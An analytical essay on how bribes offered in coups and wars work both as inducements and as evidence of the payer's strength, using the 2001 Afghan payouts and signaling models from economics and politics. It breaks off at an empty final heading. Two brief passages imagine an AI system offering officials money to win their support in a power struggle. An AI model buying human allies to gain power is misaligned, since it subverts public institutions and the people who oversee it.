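# Payment as inducement and payment as evidence of the payer's strength

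## The two effects of a bribe

In civil wars, coups and invasions, contenders for power often pay officers and officials on the other side to desert. The payment makes the recipient richer, and it also affects his judgment of who will win. He has to guess the winner because his post and perhaps his life depend on it, and the offer of money is part of his evidence. It may mean that the contender is strong enough to have cash to spare, or that he is desperate for allies.

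An episode from the 2001 American campaign against the Taliban in Afghanistan shows how hard it is to tell why a man took the money. *CIA Led Way With Cash Handouts*, an extract from the journalist Bob Woodward's book *Bush at War*, describes how the Americans offered a Taliban commander $50,000 to change sides. He said he would think about it. A Special Forces team then directed a precision bomb right outside his headquarters. The next day the Americans called him back and offered $40,000, and he accepted.

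The offer had gone down by a fifth, so something other than the money changed his mind, unless he had meant to accept all along and was only haggling. The obvious candidate is the bomb, which gave him reason to think that the Americans would win and to fear what they would do to him in the meantime. Most of the difficulty in interpreting cases like this one is in separating those two reasons from each other and from the cash.

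The payer is the contender for power who offers money for support, and the recipient is the official, officer or soldier to whom he offers it. Defection is leaving the side one serves for its rival. The inducement is the effect a payment has through its value to the recipient, with his beliefs held fixed. The evidence effect is the change the payment causes in his belief that the payer will win. In the commander's case, most of the evidence probably came from the bomb and little from the dollars. But a payment can also supply evidence, and then it has both effects on the recipient.

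Economists have made this distinction for wages and bonuses. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) analyse an employer, teacher or parent who knows something about a task that the worker, pupil or child does not. The employer, knowing this fact, chooses a reward. The worker sees the reward, considers it alongside any private hints he has, and decides how hard to try. The reward affects him directly, through what he stands to gain given what he already knows, and indirectly, through what he infers about why the employer chose it. The inference is often unwelcome, since a boss who offers an unusually large bonus may know that the job is unusually nasty. A laboratory experiment, *Bad News*, separated the two effects and found that both occurred at once. In a struggle for power, the hidden fact is the payer's own strength, and the recipient must decide whether to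 stake his future on it.

An official who received a lavish offer of money from an AI system would likewise have to decide what the money was worth to him and what he could infer from the offer about the system's chances of winning.

### The recipient's calculation

Suppose that the recipient has two choices, to join the payer or to stay loyal, and that the payer then either wins or loses. Six quantities settle what he should do:

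- p is the probability, in his own estimate, that the payer wins.
- b is the up-front payment, money that he receives before anyone knows the outcome and keeps whoever wins.
- R is the contingent reward, the money, office or safety that he gets only if he has joined and the payer wins.
- L is the penalty he suffers if he has joined and the payer loses.
- M is the penalty he suffers if he has stayed loyal and the payer wins.
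- S is the value of his post if he has stayed loyal and the old side survives.

If he joins, he has b for certain, a chance p of gaining R and a chance 1 − p of suffering L. On average that comes to b + pR − (1 − p)L. If he stays, he keeps his post with probability 1 − p and suffers the victor's penalty with probability p, which comes to (1 − p)S − pM. Joining is at least as good as staying when

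b + pR − (1 − p)L ≥ (1 − p)S − pM

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

p ≥ (L + S − b) / (R + M + L + S)

The right-hand side is his threshold belief, the lowest probability of the payer's victory at which he gains by defecting. The numerator is his loss from joining if the payer is defeated, minus the bribe. The denominator is his total stake in the outcome.

The inducement effect of a payment lowers the threshold, while the evidence effect raises or lowers p without changing the threshold.

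Nobody recorded what the Taliban commander thought he had to gain and lose, so these figures are illustrative. In thousands of dollars, let R be 100, M 100, L 200 and S 100. L, the penalty for joining a loser, is the largest, on the guess that a regime punishes its own deserters harder than a conqueror punishes an enemy officer who held out. The fraction is then (300 − b)/500.

| Up-front payment | Threshold belief | Threshold belief if all the stakes are ten times larger |
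|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $40,000 | 0.52 | 0.592 |
| $50,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Suppose a man gives the payer a 45 percent chance. He refuses $50,000, because joining would leave him $25,000 worse off on average than staying, and he would need $75,000 to switch. If something raises his estimate to 55 percent, he accepts $40,000 and is $15,000 better off on average. He would still refuse to join for nothing, since without payment he needs an estimate of 60 percent, so in this example the change of belief and the money are both necessary.

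The pattern matches the commander's behaviour: he hesitated at $50,000 and agreed at $40,000. The numbers show only that a man can sensibly, and without panicking, accept a smaller bribe after a larger one has failed to persuade him. They don't establish that the commander's beliefs changed by ten points, or at all.

The formula measures danger and money on one scale and assumes that the recipient cares only about averages, which is a poor description of someone with a family in the next village. It also assumes that the payer's promise of R is reliable. Loyalty, faith and shame have no terms of their own, although they can be counted as a higher S or a higher L, and for some men they will raise the threshold above any probability that a payer could persuade them of. The sum b is what the cash is worth to the recipient, which may differ from its face value. A commander who divided $50,000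 equally among 250 men would have had $200 for each, and how much that was worth to him would depend on what other means he had of keeping them.

### The price of belief

Because the stakes in the example add up to 500, each percentage point in the recipient's estimate is worth 5, or $5,000, to him. A ten-point rise does as much to bring him over as $50,000 in cash. The Americans cut their offer by $10,000, which is worth two points. If the bomb raised the commander's estimate by more than two points, the second offer was better for him than the first.

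The exchange rate depends on how much is at stake. If R, M, L and S are each ten times larger, the total is 5,000 and one point of belief is worth $50,000. The $50,000 that lowered the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 now lowers it only to 0.59. That sum may decide the matter for a minor officer who expects a fine or a lost salary if he guesses wrong, but it is hardly an inducement to a minister or general who expects the firing squad. For them, almost any real news about who is winning will outweigh it.

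A payment of b makes joining more attractive by b plus the change in p times the total stakes. The second term, the evidence effect, is larger than the first whenever the change in p exceeds b divided by the total stakes. For a $50,000 payment, that threshold is ten percentage points with the smaller stakes and one percentage point with the larger stakes.

The same arithmetic applies if the recipient takes a generous offer as a sign that the payer is short of friends, and so lowers his estimate of the payer's chances. A fall of ten points cancels the value of the $50,000 when the stakes are smaller, and a fall of one point cancels it when they are larger. A larger fall in either case leaves the payer worse placed than if he had kept his money. A bribe is therefore most likely to backfire when offered to the people whose support matters most, provided that their stakes are high and the bribe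 has not grown in proportion.

That proviso matters, because a payer who offers $500,000 against the larger stakes again faces a threshold of 0.50. In Afghanistan the price did rise with rank. The rates Woodward reports include $10,000 for a sub-commander with dozens of fighters and $50,000 for a bigger commander with hundreds. But these rates follow the number of fighters a man brings, which is his value to the payer. What he personally stands to lose need not rise at the same rate, since each commander has only one life. Whether payment rises in step with the stakes has to be judged case by case.

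### What the bomb did

A bomb outside a man's headquarters is a threat as well as a demonstration of strength, and the threat can change his answer without changing his estimate of who will win the war. For example, the bomb might persuade the recipient at 45 percent, who refused $50,000, only that the Americans will deal harshly with him if they win and he has held out. If M then rises from 100 to 200, the denominator becomes 600, and the threshold for an offer of $40,000 drops to 0.43. His p is still 0.45, so he accepts the smaller sum.

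He may also fear the next bomb. The expected loss from refusing today counts just as cash does, whoever wins the war later. If avoiding that danger is worth $35,000 to him, a $40,000 payment has the same effect as $75,000, the price at which a man at 45 percent switches sides. So a ten-point rise in belief, a doubling of the penalty for holding out, and a modest fear of dying this week all predict the same telephone call.

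Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model groups that influence officials with both bribes and threats. The title, "silver or lead", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges. They trace the distinction to Jeremy Bentham, who contrasted "alluring" influence, or bribery, with "coercive" influence, which he called terrorism. They point out that when groups can only bribe, an official can always decline, so he has no cause to complain of pressure. A threat makes it unsafe to refuse. Like an inducement, it changes what the official gets from each choice and does not require him to change his view of who will govern. A Colombian judge who took the silver needed to believe only that the cartel could harm him, not that it was about to win power in Bogotá.

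In a war the two beliefs are harder to separate, because being able to reach a commander in his headquarters also makes a force more likely to win. Henry Crumpton, who ran the CIA's side of the campaign and appears in Woodward's account as "Hank", described the method as a carrot and a stick in CBS News' *Ex-CIA Operative Comes Out of the Shadows*. His teams offered tribal leaders a reward for cooperating and attacked Taliban leaders who had turned them down. The next day they took the same offer to the leader next door and found him "much more amenable".

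Crumpton's account is more useful here than the story of the $40,000, because the offer stayed the same. Extra money cannot explain why the neighbour was readier to deal. Overnight he had learned that the Americans killed people who refused them, and that they were able to. The first fact makes refusing more dangerous and the second raises p. Crumpton had no reason to care which of them persuaded the neighbour, and his description doesn't show which did. He was also describing his own success, eight years later.

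### The timing of the defections

The timing of the Taliban's defections is better evidence on belief. Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, drew on 46 interviews with American participants and found that the great majority of defections came after the war had turned against the Taliban. He dates the turn in the north to November 5, when troops of the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main Afghan opponents, broke through a line near the village of Bai Beche that the Taliban had committed all their available reserves to holding. Special Forces commanders in the north reported few if any defections before that day. The largest mass defections came with the fall of two northern cities, Mazar-e-Sharif on November 10 and Konduz on November 26. Biddle concludes that the defections were "effects not causes" of the Taliban's defeat.

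The CIA had been handing out cash in Afghanistan since late September. Woodward reports that in October, intercepted radio traffic suggested the Taliban were unimpressed by the bombing, and the leader of the first CIA team cabled headquarters that the Taliban thought they could survive it. He predicted that they would break after a few days of sustained attack on their front lines. There was little defection while the Taliban expected to hold out and a great deal once they were losing, as one would expect if beliefs about who would win mattered more than the money.

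The timing is not proof, because Biddle's defections include men whom nobody paid, and it is unclear how much cash Taliban commanders were offered before the battle. Defeat at Bai Beche also made refusal more dangerous, so the problem with the bomb recurs on a larger scale. Biddle's findings are strong evidence against the idea that money alone brought down the Taliban. They are compatible with money having persuaded men whose estimates were already rising, like the man whose estimate is 55 percent, who joins for $40,000 but would not have joined for nothing.

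Few of al Qaeda's foreign fighters, who fought alongside the Taliban, defected voluntarily at any stage. Biddle describes them as resolute, which may be enough to explain this. The formula gives another possible reason, which would apply even to the less resolute. Abdul Rashid Dostum, one of the Northern Alliance's generals, reportedly preferred killing foreigners to trusting them in his own ranks. A man who expects the victor to treat him the same whether he joins or holds out has nothing to gain from picking the winner. In the illustrative figures, his R is −100, which cancels M, and the threshold with no cash is 300/300, or 1. He would therefore break even by defecting only if he were certain that the payer would win.

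Some commanders neither stayed loyal nor joined the payer, the two choices in the formula. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Operation Enduring Payouts*, cash encouraged some Taliban commanders to switch sides and others to abandon their positions and go home. Paying a commander to go home costs less than paying him to switch sides. Suppose that a man who goes home forfeits his post and the payer's reward, and that neither side punishes him. If he gives the payer a 45 percent chance of winning, staying loyal is worth $10,000 to him on average. Joining for $50,000 leaves him $15,000 down, while going home with the same payment leaves him with $50,000. A payer who needs a gap in the enemy's line more than another ally can therefore succeed with a recipient who still thinks the payer will probably lose.

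This account rests on one-sided testimony. The same newspaper found that most Afghan commanders denied taking payoffs, although it thought the evidence was against them. It also quoted a former CIA officer who said that the Americans had reconquered the country by bribery and negotiation "with help from air power". Woodward worked from American notes and interviews with people involved in the decisions in Washington. The commander who took $40,000 has left no account of why he did, or of whether he would have accepted $50,000 if the Americans had waited another day.

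### When the money itself is evidence

The bomb was good evidence of American strength because the Taliban's other enemies could not have produced it. A payment is evidence only under similar conditions, which Bénabou and Tirole state for rewards in general. The payer must know something relevant that the recipient does not, and that knowledge must affect how willing he is to pay. If eventual winners and losers would all make the same offer, the recipient learns nothing from it, and the payment is only an inducement.

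For a bribe to show the payer's strength, the recipient also has to know whose money it is. Woodward writes that the CIA often hid its part when talks with Taliban commanders began. A commander who thought the cash came from the Northern Alliance could still spend it, but he could hardly infer that the United States was serious about the war. With allies, the agency made its role clear. The leader of its first team put $500,000 in front of the Northern Alliance's intelligence chief, instead of the usual $200,000, because he thought the larger pile would be more impressive.

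The second offer to the commander may itself have been evidence of the Americans' strength. A payer who badly needs a man usually raises his offer when the man hesitates. The Americans lowered theirs, which a shrewd commander could have taken as a sign that they expected to manage without him. If he did, the $10,000 cut weakened the inducement by two points but may have more than made up for that by increasing his belief in their strength. This is speculation about one telephone call, but it shows that the evidence effect need not grow with the sum.

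The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which here means how much more probable a payment is from a payer who will win than from one who will lose. A recipient who gives the payer a 45 percent chance of winning needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to raise his estimate to 55 percent, since the odds must move from 45:55 to 55:45. A bomb that lands on request beside a particular building easily exceeds that ratio. It is less clear that $50,000 in cash does, since many contenders who are about to lose can still find that much.

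## When spending shows strength

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, determines how far an offer of money should move the recipient's estimate. The rule is simplest in odds. A 45 percent chance of victory means odds of 45 to 55, or about 0.82, and

odds after the offer = odds before the offer × likelihood ratio

If 60 percent of eventual winners in the payer's position would offer the recipient $50,000, and 30 percent of eventual losers would, then winners are twice as likely as losers to make the offer. The same is true if the figures are 6 percent and 3 percent. A surprising offer is therefore stronger evidence than a routine one only if losers are especially unlikely to make it compared with winners.

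Suppose the man in the earlier example, who gives the payer a 45 percent chance, is an official. On the illustrative figures, he needs an estimate of 0.60 to join for nothing and 0.50 to join for $50,000. An offer with a ratio of 2 doubles his odds to 1.64, a probability of 0.62. He would now join even without the cash, because the offer has raised his estimate above 0.60. An offer with a ratio of one half cuts his odds to 0.41 and his estimate to 0.29. He then refuses the $50,000, and his price rises from $75,000 before the offer to about $155,000 after it.

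The cash and the evidence can both help persuade him. The $50,000 lowers his threshold to 0.50, so the offer persuades him if its ratio is above 1.22. A token gift, worth nothing to him, would need a ratio above 1.83.

He can also learn from not getting an offer. If 60 percent of winners and 30 percent of losers would approach him, then 40 percent of winners and 70 percent of losers would not. The ratio for no offer is 40/70, or about 0.57, and once he is sure that none is coming, his estimate should fall to 0.32.

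### A bribe that backfires

Offering money can lose the payer a supporter who would have joined for free. Suppose that another official gives the payer a 62 percent chance of winning. This is above his threshold of 60 percent, so he would join without payment and be $10,000 better off on average than if he stayed. Before he acts, the payer's agent offers him $50,000. The official believes that losers make such offers twice as often as winners do, so he lowers his estimate to 45 percent. The money lowers his threshold only to 50 percent, so joining would now leave him about $25,000 worse off on average than staying, and he refuses the offer.

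The payer loses this official at any ratio below about 0.61. If all the official's stakes were ten times larger, the payer would lose him at any ratio below 0.88.

A larger sum might still work. The official whose estimate has fallen to 0.45 would join for a little over $75,000, provided that the increase did not make him even more suspicious. Kenkel (2019), in *Signaling Policy Intentions in Fundraising*, finds a similar choice in a model of election campaigns, where the hidden fact is a candidate's policy rather than his strength. High spending may lead the median voter to think a candidate is extreme. Candidates sympathetic to special interests therefore either spend enough to overcome that impression or raise no money, which conceals their intentions. A payer courting officials who already lean his way can also ask for their support without offering money.

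### Why losers might not match the offer

To justify a likelihood ratio above 1, the recipient needs a reason to think that losers would make the offer less often than winners. The best-known reason comes from labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can judge applicants whose ability they cannot observe before hiring them. Employers can observe education, and Spence assumed that more able people can acquire it with less money and effort.

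In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, however much schooling they have. A quantity y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, is more productive, so he pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Reaching y* therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. The raise isn't worth the cost to the less productive workers if y* is more than 1, and it is worth the cost to the more productive ones if y* is less than 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, which confirms the employer's belief. Although the education teaches them nothing useful, the employer can infer their productivity from their willingness to pay for it.

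Spence called the assumption that signaling costs fall as ability rises critical. Without it, everyone would invest in the signal in the same way, and the employer could not tell them apart. A costly signal, in this sense, is an act that reveals a hidden quality because it costs more for those who lack that quality, so a high cost alone is not enough.

The same reasoning applies to a payer who may be strong or weak. Suppose a reputation for strength is worth $100,000 to him in either case. Each dollar he spends on bribes costs him one dollar if he is strong and the equivalent of three if he is weak, because a weak payer has to take the money out of his soldiers' wages.

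| Payment | Net gain to a strong payer | Net gain to a weak payer |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| $120,000 | −$20,000 | −$260,000 |

A strong payer and a weak payer would both spend $20,000 to look strong, and neither would spend $120,000. A payment between about $33,000 and $100,000 shows that the payer is strong, because only a strong payer gains from making it. If giving up a dollar is equally hard for both, the weak payer will match whatever the strong one spends, and no amount will show which is strong.

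Strong contenders sometimes lose, so even a payment that perfectly separates strong from weak doesn't make victory certain. If strong payers win 70 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent, an official who starts by putting the payer's chance of winning at 45 percent and becomes sure that the payer is strong should raise that estimate to 70 percent. That is a likelihood ratio of just under 3, and on these figures no payment, however large, could justify a higher one.

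Spence's employer can also correct his beliefs, because he hires repeatedly and finds out how his recruits perform. An official may live through only one coup in his career, so he can't learn from repeated cases what winners and losers pay. He may not even know what sum counts as generous. In Spence's example, any education threshold y* between 1 and 2 works, and an outsider could learn which one employers had settled on only through experience of the market.

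### When the bribe is itself the signal

In Spence's example the employer receives none of the money that applicants spend on schooling, whereas a bribe goes to the person who draws a conclusion from it. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* (Eső and Schummer, 2002) models a case of this kind. Two people want the same object, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. The higher bidder will win it and pay the lower bid, so it makes sense for each to bid what the object is worth to him. Before the auction, one of them may offer the other a fixed bribe to stay away.

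Only bidders who value the object highly make the offer, since they gain most from a rival's absence. A rival who receives it infers that he faces a keen opponent, so he expects less from the auction and is more willing to take the money. For example, suppose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the bribe is $20. Eső and Schummer's conditions imply that bidders who value the object above about $23.50 make the offer, and that rivals who value it below about $79 accept. A rival who inferred nothing from the offer would accept only if he valued the object below about $63. The inducement alone therefore persuades rivals with values up to about $63, and the evidence of the bidder's strength also persuades those with values between about $63 and $79.

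A dollar costs every bidder in this auction the same, but the offer is still informative because keen bidders gain more if it succeeds. When costs are equal, a payment is uninformative only if the gains are equal too. In a struggle for power, a bribe can therefore be a sign of either strength or weakness. The contender who would gain most from one general's support may be about to fall and bribing out of fear.

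Eső and Schummer also let the briber choose the amount. In the equilibrium they consider most plausible, the bribe rises with the briber's valuation up to a threshold. All bribers with valuations above the threshold offer the same amount, and every rival accepts it. A rival who receives this highest bribe learns that the briber's valuation is above the threshold, but not by how much.

Eső and Schummer find another equilibrium in which nobody offers a bribe, because the recipient would assume that any offer came from the weakest possible bidder. Since no offers arrive, he never sees evidence against this belief. They reject the belief as unreasonable because the weakest bidder would be paying more than the object was worth to him, but an official who has always heard that only desperate people pay bribes might still hold it.

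### Companies and their regulators

In American politics, the people who draw conclusions from spending are often not the ones who receive the money. In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) propose that corporations spend on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight an agency's decisions politically. The regulators receive none of the money, so it cannot be a direct inducement to them.

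Their model has an equilibrium in which the agency monitors large donors less than smaller ones, even though large donors comply less with the rules. In the same equilibrium, firms with publicly observable problems reduce their political spending, perhaps because a show of confidence achieves little once everyone can see the trouble. Gordon and Hafer tested these predictions using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear power plants and the political expenditures of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence for the prediction about large donors and qualified support for the one about visible problems.

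If regulators had directed their inspections at the least compliant plants, large donors would have received more attention, so the finding suggests that the money affected the agency's judgment of which companies it was wise to provoke. But the donations may simply have bought friends in Congress who could make trouble for the agency. In that case, the regulators were responding to a threat, as the Taliban commander may have responded to the bomb. *Flexing Muscle* is also part of a long dispute over whether companies get anything for their contributions. *Power Play*, a study of electric utilities, attributes the lack of a clear answer partly to a shortage of natural experiments. Firms choose how much to give, and whatever leads them to give more may also affect how regulators treat them.

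In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel studied nearly two decades of investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that an investigation raised a firm's lobbying spending by about 32 percent on average. About half of the investigations involved firms that lobbied, more than double the rate among firms in general.

This looks like the reverse of Gordon and Hafer's prediction about firms with problems, but both can be right because the prediction concerns troubles that are already public, while SEC investigations are usually confidential. Still, Steel's figures complicate the idea that spending shows strength, since heavy lobbying can be good evidence both that a firm will put up a fight and that it has a problem.

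### Campaign war chests

A war chest is money that a sitting politician saves for a future election. It may deter rivals even though they receive none of it. Hersch and McDougall (1994), in *Campaign War Chests as a Barrier to Entry in Congressional Races*, argue that it signals a credible commitment to run a formidable campaign against any challenger. In their statistical analysis, a large war chest reduced both the probability that anyone would contest the seat and the quality of the challengers who did. *Campaign war chests and challenger emergence in state legislative elections*, which analyzed elections in eight states, also found that incumbents' savings discouraged challengers, though less so in more professional legislatures.

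Researchers disagree about whether war chests keep strong challengers away. Goodliffe's *When Do War Chests Deter?* (2005) lists five studies on each side. The article opens with Alfonse D'Amato, who won a Senate seat from New York in 1980 with just 45 percent of the vote. Elizabeth Holtzman, who lost to him by 88,000 votes, planned to run again in 1986. D'Amato raised over $4 million before that election season began, and Holtzman decided not to run. One of her aides said the money was a large part of the reason.

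Few people thought that D'Amato was among the strongest incumbents, yet he had raised more early money than any other. Goodliffe's model explains why. The strongest incumbents don't need a large war chest, because strong challengers avoid them anyway. Among the incumbents who deter strong challengers, the weakest have to save the most, so a challenger who took larger savings as a sign of greater strength would rank them in the wrong order.

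The model also assumes that the challenger already knows how strong the incumbent is, so she learns nothing about him from his war chest. It deters her because he can spend it on beating her. A war chest can deter challengers as money to spend against them, as evidence of the incumbent's strength, or as both, and a finding that it deters them does not show which.

*Money Talks* (Epstein and Zemsky 1995) treats fundraising as a signal and offers another reason for the mixed results. In its model, incumbents can raise money to deter strong challengers, but the data will show a relationship between the money raised and challenger quality only under very limited circumstances. The paper concludes that earlier tests underestimated the deterrent effect. This may be right, but an effect that rarely shows up in the data is also hard to disprove.

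Money and victory go together in American elections. Political scientist Danielle Thomsen's book on fundraising draws on more than four decades of data, according to UC Irvine's *The Money Signal* (2026). In *How the money chase governs our elections*, an interview with Grossmann (2025), Thomsen discussed the finding that the candidate who raises the most wins 92 percent of the time, in both primaries and general elections. In a two-candidate race, the winner is then 11.5 times as likely as the loser to have raised more.

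An observer would usually be wrong to multiply his odds by 11.5. Donors tend to back candidates who are likely to win anyway, as Thomsen pointed out, and the observer may already know who those are. The ratio should measure only what the money adds to what he already knows. An official has the same problem if he has watched the payer's army advance for a month and then receives a generous offer. Winning armies may well make more such offers, but he has already taken the army's advance into account.

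Top fundraisers in American campaigns now report raising an average of $200,000 to $300,000 in their first quarter, up from $50,000 to $100,000 in the 1980s and 1990s, adjusted for inflation. Yet they are no more likely to win than top fundraisers were then. This is what one would expect if the customary level of a costly signal had risen, as y* can in Spence's example, so that candidates put in more effort to convey the same thing.

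### Where the money came from

Donations can be evidence of a politician's quality when donors know more about it than others do. In a model by Dharmapala (2002), an interest group knows how effective an incumbent is, while voters and potential challengers do not. Under certain conditions, the money she raises from the group reveals her quality completely, and her war chest deters challengers for that reason alone.

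When a candidate pays for her own campaign, the money isn't evidence that other people back her. Thomsen told Grossmann about a survey experiment in which self-funding did less than donors' money to convince primary voters that a candidate could win. In real elections, most voters may not notice the difference. Thomsen asked a candidate who had put over $200,000 into her own campaign, and another who had raised a lot of money from outside the state, whether the source of their funds mattered. They said most people didn't really know where the money came from. Their competitors did know, because campaigns have to file reports with the Federal Election Commission, and rivals study them closely enough to learn the donors' occupations and family ties.

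The source of the money matters even more with a bribe, because it determines what each dollar costs the payer. Suppose he borrows the money and will repay it only if he wins. A strong payer, who wins 70 percent of the time, repays an average of 70 cents for each dollar borrowed, while a weak one repays 30 cents. Spending is therefore cheaper for the weak payer, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires. For a reputation worth $100,000, the strong payer would spend up to about $143,000 and the weak one up to about $333,000, so the weak payer can match anything the strong one is willing to spend.

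A lender who knew the payer's chances of winning would set the interest rate accordingly. To break even on loans repaid only after victory, he would demand $1.43 for each dollar lent to a strong payer and $3.33 for each dollar lent to a weak one. Each borrowed dollar would then cost either payer one dollar on average, so the amount they spent would again be no evidence of strength. The interest rate would be strong evidence, but the payer is unlikely to disclose it.

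Spending is weaker evidence of strength when the money was stolen or captured. A contender who has emptied a bank vault, and may have to abandon the city next week, gives up very little by handing the cash out. Suppose that every strong payer would offer the official $50,000, and that half of the weak payers have come into money this way and would offer it too. On the earlier figures, an official who puts the payer's chance of victory at 0.45 thinks there is a 37.5 percent chance that the payer is strong. The offer raises that chance to 55 percent and his estimate of victory to 0.52, compared with 0.70 if only strong payers made the offer. He would still accept the $50,000, narrowly, but he would no longer join for nothing. The same doubt applies to an AI system that spends from an account someone else filled.

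Seizing a treasury may itself show great strength. An official who has already heard about the seizure should not count it again as evidence when he receives some of the cash.

Hiding a backer can make a payer look weaker or stronger than he is. The CIA's secrecy with Taliban commanders hid American strength from them. A contender who conceals a foreign sponsor may gain, because the official will credit him with wealth that belongs to someone else and may stop arriving. Secret sponsorship can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose two of the contender's allies, apparently acting separately, each make an offer with a likelihood ratio of 2. An official whose estimate is 0.45 and who treats the offers as independent multiplies his odds by 4 and reaches 0.77. If the same sponsor is behind both offers and would never have made one without the other, he should multiply his odds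 by only 2, which gives 0.62.

Spending that the recipient cannot verify is weaker evidence still. The agent of a losing side can claim as easily as the agent of a winning one that the payer has already bought six colonels, so the ratio is close to 1 unless the official can ask the colonels. He can count his own $50,000, but he can't tell whether the payer has a hundred more bundles or has just handed over the last one. A candidate for Congress can look up online how much a rival has raised, but bribes have no public register. Secrecy protects the recipient from his own side and also prevents him from finding out how many others the payer has approached, and at what price.

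## When spending shows weakness, or nothing

Even an official who could see every bribe could not assume that the contender who paid the most was the strongest. Support is worth most when the contest is close, because a contender who is almost certain to win has little need of another supporter, and one who is almost certain to lose gets little for his money.

Suppose five garrisons hold a capital and the payer needs three of them. Each of four commanders will join him with probability q, independently of the others. He is considering paying the fifth, who would otherwise stay loyal. The fifth commander changes the result only if exactly two of the other four join, which has probability 6q²(1 − q)². If the capital is worth $1 million to the payer, he would pay at most $1 million times this probability. The least the fifth commander would accept can be calculated from the stakes in the Taliban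 commander example, if the fifth commander knows the payer's chances and allows for his own effect on them.

| Chance that each of the others joins | Payer's chance without the fifth commander | Payer's chance with him | Most the payer would offer | Least the commander would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 5.2% | $48,600 | about $284,000 |
| 50% | 31% | 69% | $375,000 | about $31,000 |
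| 90% | 95% | 99.6% | $48,600 | nothing |

Only the payer in the even contest buys the commander, because the weak payer won't meet his price and the strong payer gets him for free.

The same offer from the same payer should then raise one official's estimate of the payer's chances and lower another's, depending on what each believed before. Suppose that weak payers win 10 percent of the time, middling ones 50 percent and strong ones 90 percent, and that only middling payers make offers. A pessimist gives the payer a 60 percent chance of being weak, 30 percent of being middling and 10 percent of being strong, so he puts the chance of victory at 30 percent. An optimist swaps the figures for weak and strong and puts it at 70 percent. After an offer, both know that the payer is middling and move to 50 percent. The offer's likelihood ratio, for victory against defeat, is 2.3 for the pessimist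 and 0.43 for the optimist.

### A ruler under attack

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, find that only the middling act in a model of a policy maker who defends the status quo against many small opponents. Their main example is a central bank defending a fixed exchange rate against speculators. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, gives a version with explicit formulas. With a ruler as the policy maker, it runs as follows:

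1. The ruler learns his own strength, θ. The regime falls if the share of opponents who attack exceeds θ, so a ruler with a strength of 0.3 can survive an attack by up to 30 percent of them.
2. He sets r, the cost that each opponent bears by attacking. Leaving it at the baseline, r₀, is free. Raising it to r′ costs him ½(r′ − r₀)².
3. Each opponent sees r and gets a private hint of θ, which may be wrong by up to σ in either direction. Then he attacks or stays at home. An attacker pays r and gains 1 if the regime falls.
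4. The ruler gives up or holds on. Holding on is worth θ minus the share of opponents attacking.

In the equilibrium that Lukyanov studies, the ruler raises r to r′ only if his strength lies between two limits:

lower limit = ½(r′ − r₀)²

upper limit = 2σ + [1 − 2σ/(1 − r₀)] × lower limit

With a baseline of 0.2, an intervention of 0.8 and noise of 0.2, the lower limit is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 and the upper limit is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.49. The examples of five rulers show why only those between these limits act.

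| Ruler's strength | Share attacking if he does nothing | Value to him of doing nothing | Value to him of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | everyone | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 28% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 0.53 | 8% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | nobody | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The weakest ruler doesn't try to save his throne because saving it would cost more than it is worth to him. The ruler at 0.30 acts because he would otherwise fall. The ruler at 0.45 would survive anyway, but preventing the attack costs him less than enduring it. At 0.53 the attack is so small that the ruler tolerates it, and above about 0.56 there is no attack.

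Opponents who see no intervention can work out that the ruler is either very weak or fairly strong. An opponent whose hint is 0.362 knows from the hint alone that θ lies between 0.162 and 0.562. Rulers with θ between 0.18 and 0.49 would have intervened, so the remaining possibilities are a range of weak rulers 0.018 wide and a range of strong ones 0.072 wide. The chance that the regime will fall is therefore one in five. Since attacking costs 0.2, he is indifferent between attacking and staying at home. Opponents with lower hints attack, and those with higher hints stay at home.

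An onlooker who has no hint of his own and thinks any strength from 0 to 1 equally likely would at first put the ruler's average strength at 0.5 and his chance of survival at 82 percent. If the ruler intervenes, the onlooker should lower his estimate of average strength to about 0.34 but raise the chance of survival to 100 percent, because in this equilibrium nobody attacks a ruler who has intervened. If the ruler does nothing, the onlooker should lower the chance of survival to 74 percent. An official who wants only to be on the winning side should therefore be reassured by an intervention, even though it shows that the ruler is not among the strongest.

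Nobody in the game receives money. The ruler's tool makes attacking less attractive, for example by raising interest rates for speculators or policing protesters more heavily. Treating this tool as loyalty pay is an interpretation, though a fairly natural one where a soldier forfeits his pay by deserting, since the pay then makes desertion more costly. Angeletos and his co-authors also note that their main result holds even if the tool doesn't affect opponents directly and the ruler simply burns money.

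The formulas also roughly separate the direct effect of r from its effect as evidence. If r were fixed in advance for every ruler, opponents would learn nothing about θ from it, and the regime would fall whenever θ was below 1 − r. With r fixed at 0.5, only rulers with θ above 0.5 would survive. When rulers choose to raise r to 0.5, and opponents understand the choice as a signal, every ruler with θ above 0.045 survives. Nearly all of that improvement comes from what opponents infer and how they expect one another to react.

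Those expectations could have been different. Angeletos and colleagues show that the game has many equilibria, in which opponents respect different levels of r. In another equilibrium, opponents ignore r, so no ruler raises it and, with the figures above, every ruler weaker than 0.8 falls. An official who sees his ruler raise the army's pay would need to know how other officials interpret pay rises, which depends on how they think he interprets them.

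### The signal of fear

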